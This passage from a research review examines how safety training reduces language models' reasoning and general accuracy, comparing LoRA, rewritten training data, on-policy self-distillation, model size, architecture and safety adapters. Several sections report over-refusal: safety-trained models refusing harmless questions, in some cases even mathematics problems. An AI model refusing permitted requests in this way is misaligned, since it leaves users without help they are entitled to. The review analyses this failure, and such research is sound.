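| Llama, LoRA | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Qwen, starting model | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Qwen, all weights trained | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |

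LoRA removed most of the tax here. Mou and colleagues also trained all of Qwen's weights on a mixture of the safety data and 12,000 general examples. That model was easier to jailbreak than the LoRA model and scored lower on every general test, so its extra loss was due to the learner. LoRA worked less well on a third model, Mistral-7B, which lost 3.5 points on MMLU.

MMLU is the one general test that both papers report. After SFT with LoRA, Llama lost 2.0 points on it in one study and 1.0 in the other. When all the weights were trained, it lost 1 point in one study and 45 in the other. Lost knowledge alone can't explain the 45-point loss, because the model scored 9 percent, and guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mou and colleagues inspected such models by hand and found that they frequently refused harmless requests.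 LoRA may therefore have prevented refusals more than it preserved knowledge.

Learning rates probably explain some of the rest. Sun and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for training all the weights. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but with a hundredfold difference, the experiment compares learning rates as well as methods. The LoRA runs with SFT and DPO had almost perfect StrongReject scores and the lowest IFEval scores, as we would expect from too much training. The choice of tests matters too, because Mou and colleagues did not use IFEval or SimpleQA, on which LoRA did especially badly.

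### When a small update is enough

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They compared training all the weights with using LoRA, at a learning rate of 0.00005 for both. Training all the weights made the models safe but less accurate at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their accuracy close to the original, although the largest model still became slightly less accurate at programming.

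The rank of a LoRA update is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a rank of 1 was enough for refusal training. When they trained all the weights instead, the changes in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100, far more than refusal seemed to require.

They explain the difference with a simplified problem in which a linear model first learns a base task and then a second task. The two tasks use different directions in the input, so one set of weights can do both almost perfectly. Unlimited training of all the weights on the second task nevertheless erases the first. The old weights only add a little noise to the new task, and the optimizer removes them to get rid of it. A LoRA update with just enough rank for the new task has none left over for this. If the rank is larger than necessary by Δ, the loss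 on the base task is, apart from a negligible term, at most

C × Δ / D,

where C is the loss from forgetting the base task completely, and D measures how many directions the base task is spread over. If refusal needs a rank of 1 and the developer chooses 4, then Δ is 3. A base ability with D = 100 loses at most 3 percent of C, but one with D = 6 could lose half. The task imposes almost no tax in this problem, so practically the whole loss belongs to the learner.

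Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that reasoning is spread over many directions and instruction following over fewer. To check this, they applied LoRA to a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. This agrees with the IFEval losses that Sun and colleagues found, but not with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned models kept their conversation ratings under LoRA. Those models were about five times larger and the tests were different, so either of these differences, as well as the type of ability, could explain the results.

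The goal of the training also affects the LoRA rank it needs. When Lin and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, alignment was poor at ranks from 16 up until the rank reached 512. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also restricted LoRA to these layers and needed a rank of only 1. This may be because learning to refuse is a much simpler change than learning what people prefer in general. Lin and colleagues may also have set the learning rate too low, since they used the same rate for LoRA as for training all the weights.

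### When capability training erodes safety

The update rule also matters when a developer trains a safe model to do something new. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six training objectives. The first three were SFT, DPO, and SFT with a KL penalty. The fourth, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines SFT with a term that favors preferred answers over rejected ones. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, adds a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt. The sixth, inoculation prompting, inserts an explicit request for bad behavior into half the training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with the request.

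After training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about equally easy to jailbreak under every objective. After several hundred thousand tokens, its vulnerability differed by objective, rising most steeply under SFT and DPO. All six objectives used LoRA with the same rank, so LoRA on its own does not prevent this increase in vulnerability.

The paper's averages support its recommendation of ORPO for limiting vulnerability, but not its recommendation of the KL penalty. Across all amounts of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time with ORPO, 8.5 percent with SFT and 11.5 percent with the KL penalty, the highest rate of the six objectives. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, which may have been too small to have much effect. In the other three subjects, the averages all fell between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, too close to rank the objectives.

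ORPO's safety also came with lower accuracy in mathematics. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0 percent of the problems, and jailbreaks succeeded 8.7 percent of the time. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 73.5 and 9.3 percent. A developer who chose ORPO over inoculation prompting would give up 13.5 points of accuracy to lower the jailbreak success rate by 0.6 points.

DPO and ORPO also received unsafe answers as examples to reject, while SFT did not, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed. ORPO's advantage over SFT may therefore come from this extra training signal. Comparing ORPO with DPO is fairer because both had the unsafe answers. ORPO's average jailbreak rate was 6.8 percent, and DPO's was 9.1 percent.

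### Keeping a lesson from spreading

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways to teach a model something narrow without changing its behavior elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model misbehave on other subjects too. Mixing about 300 examples of good behavior into the training data made general behavior slightly worse. Giving those examples more weight improved general behavior, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

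A KL penalty on the same prompts as the mixed training worked much better and, together with a version of DPO, gave the best frontier. The improvement therefore came from how the developers used the prompts. But the penalty also uses more information, because the original model supplies a probability for every possible next token, while an example answer shows only one token at each position.

This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found the KL penalty weaker than averaging. But they applied the penalty only to the prompts the model was training on, whereas Azarbal and colleagues applied it to examples of the behavior they wanted to keep. InstructGPT's penalty was also limited to training prompts, which is probably why it failed.

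Their second experiment taught the small model Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also started agreeing with users who were wrong. To counter this, the researchers used examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Projecting the mathematics gradients away from the gradients on these examples gave the best combination of accuracy and honesty, although the results varied widely over six runs. A LoRA method designed to keep the two lessons in separate directions did poorly.

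No update rule fully made up for training examples on the wrong subject. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when it was trained on corrections about that subject.

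## Safety training of reasoning models and the role of the data

Safety training can halve a reasoning model's accuracy or barely reduce it, depending on the training examples. These examples usually contain both the reasoning steps and the final answer, so researchers can keep the harmful questions fixed and change only the responses the model learns to write.

### The experiment that named the safety tax

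*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified version of the process DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, in which a developer first trains a chat model to reason and then trains it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers started from an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, and applied SFT to all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

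The study compared two sets of safety training examples. In DirectRefusal, which was made for this comparison, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other set, sampled from the SafeChain dataset, has long reasoning that differs from question to question. Accuracy in the table is the average over competition mathematics, the broader MATH-500 test and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

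| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than the chat model it came from. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but left many more harmful answers. Both results could lie on the true frontier between safety and accuracy if it gets steeper as harmful answers approach zero, so this table cannot show that either loss was avoidable.

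Training on SafeChain examples lowered LIMO's GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. The model did not become safer, so a gain in safety cannot explain the eight-point loss. For a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, though the share of harmful answers also fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A larger model from the same family had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar text lowers performance less.

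Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable, but they tie it to training for reasoning and safety one after the other. They used only SFT and left reinforcement learning to future work. Both sets of safety examples consisted entirely of harmful questions, so nothing in the safety training rewarded the model for continuing to solve problems.

### Rewriting the examples

SFT makes every word of an example more likely, including words that have nothing to do with refusing. If another model wrote the example, part of each update teaches the trained model to reason like that other model, and this may carry over to mathematics. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this distribution-mismatch account of the safety tax.

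In this method, the model to be safety-trained first restates each training example's reasoning and answer in its own words. A filter restores the original text when a rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task. SFT then proceeds as usual. The main experiments used s1.1-7B, which before safety training averaged 57.8 percent accuracy on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3 percent of harmful prompts.

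| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Share of loss recovered | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

R1-ACT gives the cleanest result, because rewriting its data doubled accuracy with no change in average safety. The harmful questions, the network and the optimizer settings were the same, so the 21 points that rewriting recovered had been lost because of the training signal, not the task or the architecture. With DirectRefusal, rewriting the data reduced safety somewhat. The same happened with the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, where rewriting raised accuracy from 47.0 to 60.1 percent but lowered resistance to jailbreaks on WildJailbreak from 91.6 to 82.0 percent.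 Some of the accuracy recovered there may have come from trading away safety.

It is less clear that a mismatch in style was the cause, because rewriting also replaces a fixed sentence with wording that can vary. DirectRefusal repeats one line of reasoning 1,000 times, and the harmful examples in R1-ACT all end their reasoning with the same formula. Rewriting helped those two datasets most. It helped STAR-1 least, although DeepSeek-R1, not s1.1-7B, wrote that dataset's long reasoning about a written safety policy. If mismatched style were the whole problem, STAR-1 should have gained more.

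Models trained on a repeated formula can also learn to refuse habitually. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock refusal phrases when they answered harmless questions. They think this habit also explains why the DirectRefusal models' answers to MATH-500 shared few words with the original model's. If so, part of the measured loss in reasoning came from models refusing to do mathematics, which would help explain a fall from 81 to 27 percent on grade-school problems.

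Xie and colleagues also showed that accuracy falls as answers become less similar to those of the original model. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that starts getting mathematics wrong will write different answers whatever the reason. A better test used 600 examples and varied the share that were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0 percent when none were rewritten to 66.4 percent when all were.

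In the experiments on s1.1-7B, accuracy was still 9 to 16 points lower after the data was rewritten. When Xie and colleagues used a form of LoRA on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, accuracy was 59.2 percent, slightly above the starting model, and 98.7 percent of answers were safe, so the remaining loss on that dataset was also avoidable. LoRA had also removed most of the loss for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who had not rewritten their data to match the model. When changing either the data or the update rule recovers the same accuracy, the loss can't be divided uniquely between the signal and the learner, but both repairs show that the task did not require the loss.

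### Distance from the starting model

In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it writes as it trains. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. The model answers a prompt several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally uses fixed examples instead.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and dozens of settings for each method. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, it preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT did.

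They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting and settled on

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

the average KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on prompts from the new task. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it explained 71 percent. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58 percent in the image experiment.

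The image task shows why on-policy training keeps a network close to its starting point. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, it gives "4" a probability of 60 percent, "8" 20 percent and "7" 20 percent. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives 75 percent for "4" and 25 percent for "8". Training on a fixed label of "8" would also make the network always correct, but would change its probabilities much more. The divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.22 for the first change and 1.61 for the second.

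Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. The divergence between the two is −log of the starting model's chance of success. A model that already refuses a harmful request half of the time could therefore learn to refuse it every time at a divergence of only −log 0.5, or about 0.69, however long its refusals are. Training the model to copy someone else's wording adds divergence that refusing does not require.

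The paper's most useful experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. In the image task, SFT on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least divergence made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Fixed examples therefore did as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when they came from the right distribution.

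However, none of these tasks involved safety. Distance from the original model on the training prompts also cannot be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT lost reading ability even with a strong KL penalty on its training prompts.

### Learning to refuse from the model's own answers

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-distillation to refusals. Its method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and gives it an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones. The model being trained answers without this instruction, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's. On harmful requests, the two models' probabilities differ mostly in the first few tokens, where an opening such as "Sure" or "Here" commits the model to helping.

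They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One used SafeChain examples from a 70-billion-parameter model. The other, ThinkSafe, used fixed examples that each model had written for itself. All three drew their prompts from SafeChain. These are averages over the five models:

| Training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
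|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| Another model's examples | 63.8% | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| The model's own fixed examples | 64.8% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| On-policy (OPSA) | 67.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% |

Switching to a fixed set of each model's own examples recovered only about one point of accuracy but made the models far safer. OPSA recovered another three points and further reduced harmful answers, so the earlier loss was largely avoidable.

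Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to on-policy training. But OPSA is also trained on the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, while ThinkSafe is trained only on the token in each example. They also chose OPSA's safety instruction from 30 candidates by testing which one most often turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones. To isolate the effect of who wrote the training text, a comparison would have to keep the instruction and the form of supervision fixed.

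Under OPSA, all five models became less accurate on both mathematics tests, with losses ranging from 0.4 points to 11.6 points for the smallest model on MATH-500. The average obscures these losses because gains in programming offset most of them.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced the loss of reasoning accuracy further with *EOPSA*, which trains on fewer tokens. They found that the instruction given to the teacher changes its style as well as its safety, so much of what the student learns is irrelevant wording. EOPSA updates the student only at tokens where the teacher shifts toward caution, for example where it prefers "Wait" and the student would write "The". It also keeps training answers short until the teacher can reliably steer an unsafe answer back to safety. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, ordinary on-policy distillation trained on about 654 tokens per example, lowered reasoning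 accuracy from 62.8 to 60.5 percent, and blocked 83 percent of attacks. EOPSA trained on about seven tokens per example, lowered accuracy to 61.7 percent, and blocked 91 percent of attacks. On the other two models in the main comparison, its average loss was under half a point.

Their results also support the mismatch account. SFT on STAR-1, which R1 generated, lowered reasoning accuracy by 5.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B but by only 0.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The second model's larger size could account for some of the difference, but Qwen3-4B still lost 2.0 points.

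On-policy training did not always lead to a smaller tax. Liu and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that favors answers scoring above the average for the same prompt. Compared with SFT on STAR-1, GRPO reduced reasoning accuracy less in one of the three models and more in the other two. A model trained on its own outputs can still lose reasoning accuracy if the reward covers only safety.

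### Checked rewards and SAVeR²

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) combines on-policy training with several other changes. A short SFT stage on 100 examples teaches the model to assess a request before answering. Training then continues with GRPO on a mixture of safety and general reasoning problems, using prompts selected for medium difficulty.

Each safety answer receives four scores, for whether the reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them by following written guidelines. Rewards for mathematics and programming come from comparing the response with a known answer or testing the code.

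SAVeR² defines a prompt's difficulty as 1 minus its average reward. GRPO learns little from a prompt when every answer gets the same reward, so SAVeR² drops the easiest tenth of prompts and samples most often near the average difficulty of the rest. It uses gradient projection only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict.

Average general accuracy changed from 45.9 to 47.4 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 percent at 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 percent at 14 billion. Safety rose substantially at every size. The table shows part of the 7-billion-parameter experiment. LiveCodeBench is a test of 166 programming problems.

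| Training | WildJailbreak attacks blocked | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.2% | 92.8% | 39.8% |
| SAVeR² | 98.4% | 93.1% | 33.7% |
| Without gradient projection | 97.2% | 90.6% | 32.5% |
| Without general reasoning data | 99.2% | 90.6% | 30.1% |

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The average score supports this, but the model solved ten fewer programming problems than before. Their proof rules out a loss at each step only to a first approximation, so small losses can still accumulate.

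SAVeR² also does not show what better data achieve alone. Removing either the general reasoning problems or the projection lowered accuracy. The paper reports that training on random prompts instead of prompts selected by difficulty failed to converge, but it gives no reasoning scores for that run, so the effect of this selection on the tax is unknown.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a method from Meta that also trains for several goals at once. Its 5,000 prompts consist of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that look suspicious, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Some safety prompts come with the start of another model's dangerous or overcautious reasoning, and training rewards the model for recovering from it. The model learns only from what it writes after that point, so it does not learn to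 copy the other model's text.

Peng and colleagues report better safety, fewer needless refusals and preserved mathematical ability in two models. Safety was 12 points higher on direct requests and 21 points higher on jailbreaks than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. These results are good evidence that the loss Huang and colleagues found does not extend to joint training. They are weaker evidence that safety training sacrifices no capability, because most of the prompts were for mathematics, and some of those came from the same collections as the tests. A model trained on mathematics for the whole run might have improved more.

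### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can keep its reasoning accuracy and still become less helpful. In the experiment where training on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.4 points, the share of harmless questions the model refused rose from 1.4 to 29.2 percent. EOPSA reduced that share to 14.6 percent, still about ten times the starting rate.

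The mix of questions in the training data seems to matter more than the writing style. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten examples was enough to raise the share of safe answers from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent, so the models must largely have been able to refuse already. But those models answered only 30 to 52 percent of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes 100 harmless requests, raised the share of these questions answered to 81 percent, compared with 44 percent after training on ten harmful examples from the same dataset. All these figures come from training on the original text, so they do not show whether rewriting it helps.

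SAVeR² shows the same effect. Without extra harmless examples, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 4.7 percent before training. Adding harmless examples lowered the refusal rate to 22.3 percent but also reduced average safety from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. The reasoning scores in the table above appear to come from the version trained without the extra examples, since that version has the same WildJailbreak score, 98.4 percent. Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore have not shown that the same model has both good reasoning and the lower refusal rate.

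Over-refusal tests use questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, that a careful reader can tell apart from dangerous ones. The request contains the information needed to avoid the error, unlike in the example of 100 people who send the same question about a chemical. Most of these refusals are therefore a failure of the training signal or the learner, even when a reasoning benchmark shows no tax.

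## Experiments that change the architecture or size of the model

Better examples and better update rules recovered much of the tax without changing the network. Researchers can also change the network's size or architecture while keeping the data and the safety goal fixed. They have done this many times for size but have hardly started for architecture.

### The early results on size

The belief that large models have little or no alignment tax comes mainly from two Anthropic papers. In the first, Askell and colleagues tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 400 billion tokens. Their prompt helped the two largest models at coding but lowered the small models' scores. They suspected that it simply confused the small models.

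*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models of many sizes and averaged their accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and Lambada. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two large models did about as well as before RLHF. Their "alignment bonus" may therefore come mostly from understanding what kind of answer is required, which worked examples also teach. RLHF also made small models worse at programming and large ones better, but simply prompting a code model worked slightly better than RLHF.

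These models differed in more than size. People had given feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited the large models better, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. InstructGPT is also evidence against a simple rule that large models avoid the tax, because RLHF took 18 points off its SQuADv2 reading score even though it had 175 billion parameters.

The same paper has a cleaner result from reward models, which Bai and colleagues trained on two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the goals do conflict for a network that applies one rule to every request. They then trained models on both sets and raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 percent in the 52-billion-parameter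 model. Both models had the same comparisons and goals, so most of the small model's loss came from its size. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones and can then judge each kind differently. If so, a large network may do internally what a system would do by sorting requests between two separate models.

In the same paper, crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to those of professional writers 56 percent of the time, and the helpful-only baseline's answers 51 percent of the time. Taken alone, the difference would be a negative tax, but it was inconsistent with the crowdworkers' other rankings, and Bai and colleagues thought many of the writers' prompts were too easy.

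### Whether larger models forget less

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly measured forgetting after ordinary fine-tuning, not after safety training, and its results on the effect of model size conflict. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared released models before and after nearly 30 training stages. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly afterward, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. This count reveals losses that an average score hides, since a model that forgets 50 answers and learns 50 others keeps the same score. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with peaks in culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot somewhat less. That difference can't be attributed to size alone, because developers may train their small and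 large models differently.

Size mattered less in two studies that held the new training fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities was the same at all three sizes. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) gave the same legal or medical training to seven models with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size.

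Model family mattered more than size. After SFT on legal data, willingness to attempt underspecified requests fell by 55 percent in Gemma models and 18 percent in Llama models, while Qwen models showed no such loss. Thede and colleagues used one training configuration for every model, so some families may look fragile only because the settings suited them badly. Their overall conclusion about size also has some exceptions, since the new refusals appeared mainly in small and medium models, and smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly.

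Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own models in *Forgetting in Language Models* so they could control how much each had already learned. They cite estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a network with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained a network of this size on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on earlier text. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without this loss. A small network trained on both languages together until it stopped improving also could not do well on both, so the order of training did not cause the conflict. This part of the loss comes from the learner's size, and no update rule can prevent it.

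Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Within a released model family, the larger models have usually also learned more, so they have more to forget. That may be why Shenfeld and colleagues found no effect of size. Marek and colleagues also found that size mattered much less than whether training included a penalty on old text. When they taught a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters to write hardware design code, a penalty on text the model itself had generated almost eliminated forgetting.

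*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also found more forgetting in small models, which lost up to 80 percent of the progress they had made in pretraining. Making pretraining text 1 percent of the fine-tuning data reduced forgetting. The paper adds that forgetting can still waste more computing in a large model. For example, a small model that loses 80 percent of what 100 hours of computing achieved wastes 80 hours, while a large model that loses 2 percent of what 100,000 hours achieved wastes 2,000.

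Limited storage capacity probably does not explain the tax on refusal training, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusals with only a rank-1 update, which adds very little information. Small models can still lose a lot. OPSA training lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 11.6 points. More likely reasons are that the model has difficulty telling requests apart, or that the updates are larger than needed to teach refusals.

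### How much correction a larger model needs

Size also affects how much training a developer needs to make a model behave well, which is part of the development tax. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters the same LoRA training until each met a fixed target, such as choosing a false answer to at most 10 percent of questions. Each model's MMLU score also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. The table shows what Canale's fitted curves imply for the largest model, which has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest.

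| Behavior to correct | Examples needed, 72B against 0.5B | Computing power needed, 72B against 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | 1/185 as many | 0.8 times as much |
| Stating risky preferences, such as seeking power | 1/13 as many | 11 times as much |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 2/5 as many | 62 times as much |

For false answers and risky preferences, the compute required clearly grew more slowly than model size. For agreement with the user, the uncertainty is too large to tell. The comparison for false answers also favors large models, because the largest chose false answers only 12 percent of the time before any correction, compared with 53 percent for the smallest. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the implied compute for the largest model rose to about 17 times that of the smallest. The advantage also shrank toward the top of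 the size range, so it may not continue in larger models.

The smallest model met the targets for false answers and risky preferences in only one of six runs, because it lost too much capability during the correction. The smallest model in a second family, Qwen3, never met either target. This agrees with the early finding that small models have a larger alignment tax. However, the 2-point allowance does not show how much capability the larger models lost. Canale lists capability lost at a fixed level of safety as another measure of the burden, but uses only the amount of training. Without that measurement over a wide range of sizes, Young's prediction that part of the tax shrinks with width remains untested.

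### Swapping the architecture

No published experiment seems to have pretrained two architectures on the same data, given both the same safety training, and compared how much capability each lost at the same level of safety. So nobody knows how much of the alignment tax on current language models comes from the transformer architecture.

A transformer uses attention, which gives the model access to each earlier token individually. State-space models and related models instead keep a running, fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. Any of these choices could change how much safety training interferes with other abilities.

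*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) comes closest to changing only the architecture. Its model is largely comparable to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but replaces the layers that attend to a sliding window of recent text with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary. According to the model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the models in the Olmo series share pretraining and post-training datasets. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that the new design did better than Olmo 3 after pretraining. After post-training with the Olmo 3 recipe, it was still ahead on knowledge but had fallen behind on long reasoning problems.

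The hybrid's larger apparent tax on reasoning may come from the training recipe, which the developers had refined on transformers. They expect that adapting the data to the hybrid would help. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an account by a member of the team, notes that earlier recipes had carried over easily between models whose designs differed only slightly. Early results also depended on the software used to run the model. Identical training can therefore put one architecture at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison would have to tune the training for each. *Olmo Hybrid* did not examine safety, but its developers have released models from several stages of training, which other researchers could use to study it.

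Released models with different architectures usually differ in their training data too. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training helped Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview much less than other models. That model is a hybrid of a transformer and Mamba, a state-space design, but its pretraining data also differed. Safety scores for the finished Granite 4.0 models make the architecture a less likely explanation. IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* describes one model with 40 attention layers and three hybrids with 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba layers. Two of the hybrids are also mixture-of-experts models. All four models score between 96.3 and 97.8 on the safety test SALAD-Bench and between 84.4 and 86.6 on another, AttaQ. Hybrids can evidently be about as safe as an ordinary transformer, although the scores do not show how much the safety training reduced capability.

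Rankings of released models are even weaker evidence about architecture. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared thirteen model families and found GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 the safest. Qwen3-Next is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike Gemma 3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was safer than several models released more than a year later, including one with 36 billion parameters. The developers' priorities could explain such differences just as well as the models' design could.

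Diffusion language models differ more radically, because they start from masked or scrambled text and refine it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Simple refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an ordinary model's answer. A diffusion model doesn't have to write those tokens first, so the same training could affect its safety and capability differently. *A2D* (2025) describes the safety alignment of diffusion language models as largely unexplored.

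### Keeping safety in a separate part

If safety training disturbs a network's other abilities, a developer can put the safety function in a separate part. A sorter with two models does this, but the separate part can be much smaller than a model.

*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) attaches a side network that reads the base model's internal representations. The base model's weights stay fixed, so removing this adapter restores the original model exactly. The combined system can still lose ability. The paper warns that some of its adapters cannot start out generating the same text as the base model, and that their small representations may limit what they can generate. Another version duplicates the base model's last few layers and applies LoRA only to the duplicates, which can start as exact copies.

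In this version, part of the tax is extra computation rather than lost accuracy. In a 32-layer model, running four duplicated layers alongside the originals adds about an eighth to the computation for each token, while running a complete second model would double it. The paper compared its adapters with ordinary LoRA on Zephyr-7B, chosen because it had no explicit safety training.

A separate classifier can impose an even smaller alignment tax, but its mistakes can cause harmless requests to be refused. Bai and colleagues built a detector that measured how far a request's internal representation lay from those of ordinary helpful conversations. Without seeing any harmful examples, the best version gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one about 85 percent of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94 percent. With ten examples, even the representations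 of a 13-million-parameter model reached 86 percent. That model is 4,000 times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the added computation could be negligible.

However, a detector at 94 percent can still reject many harmless requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95 percent of harmful requests also rejects about 29 percent of harmless ones. A detector at 85 percent would reject 57 percent of harmless requests to catch the same share of harmful ones. The model behind such a detector would keep all its test scores, but many users would get no answer. As with other needless refusals, a more accurate detector could recover much of this loss.

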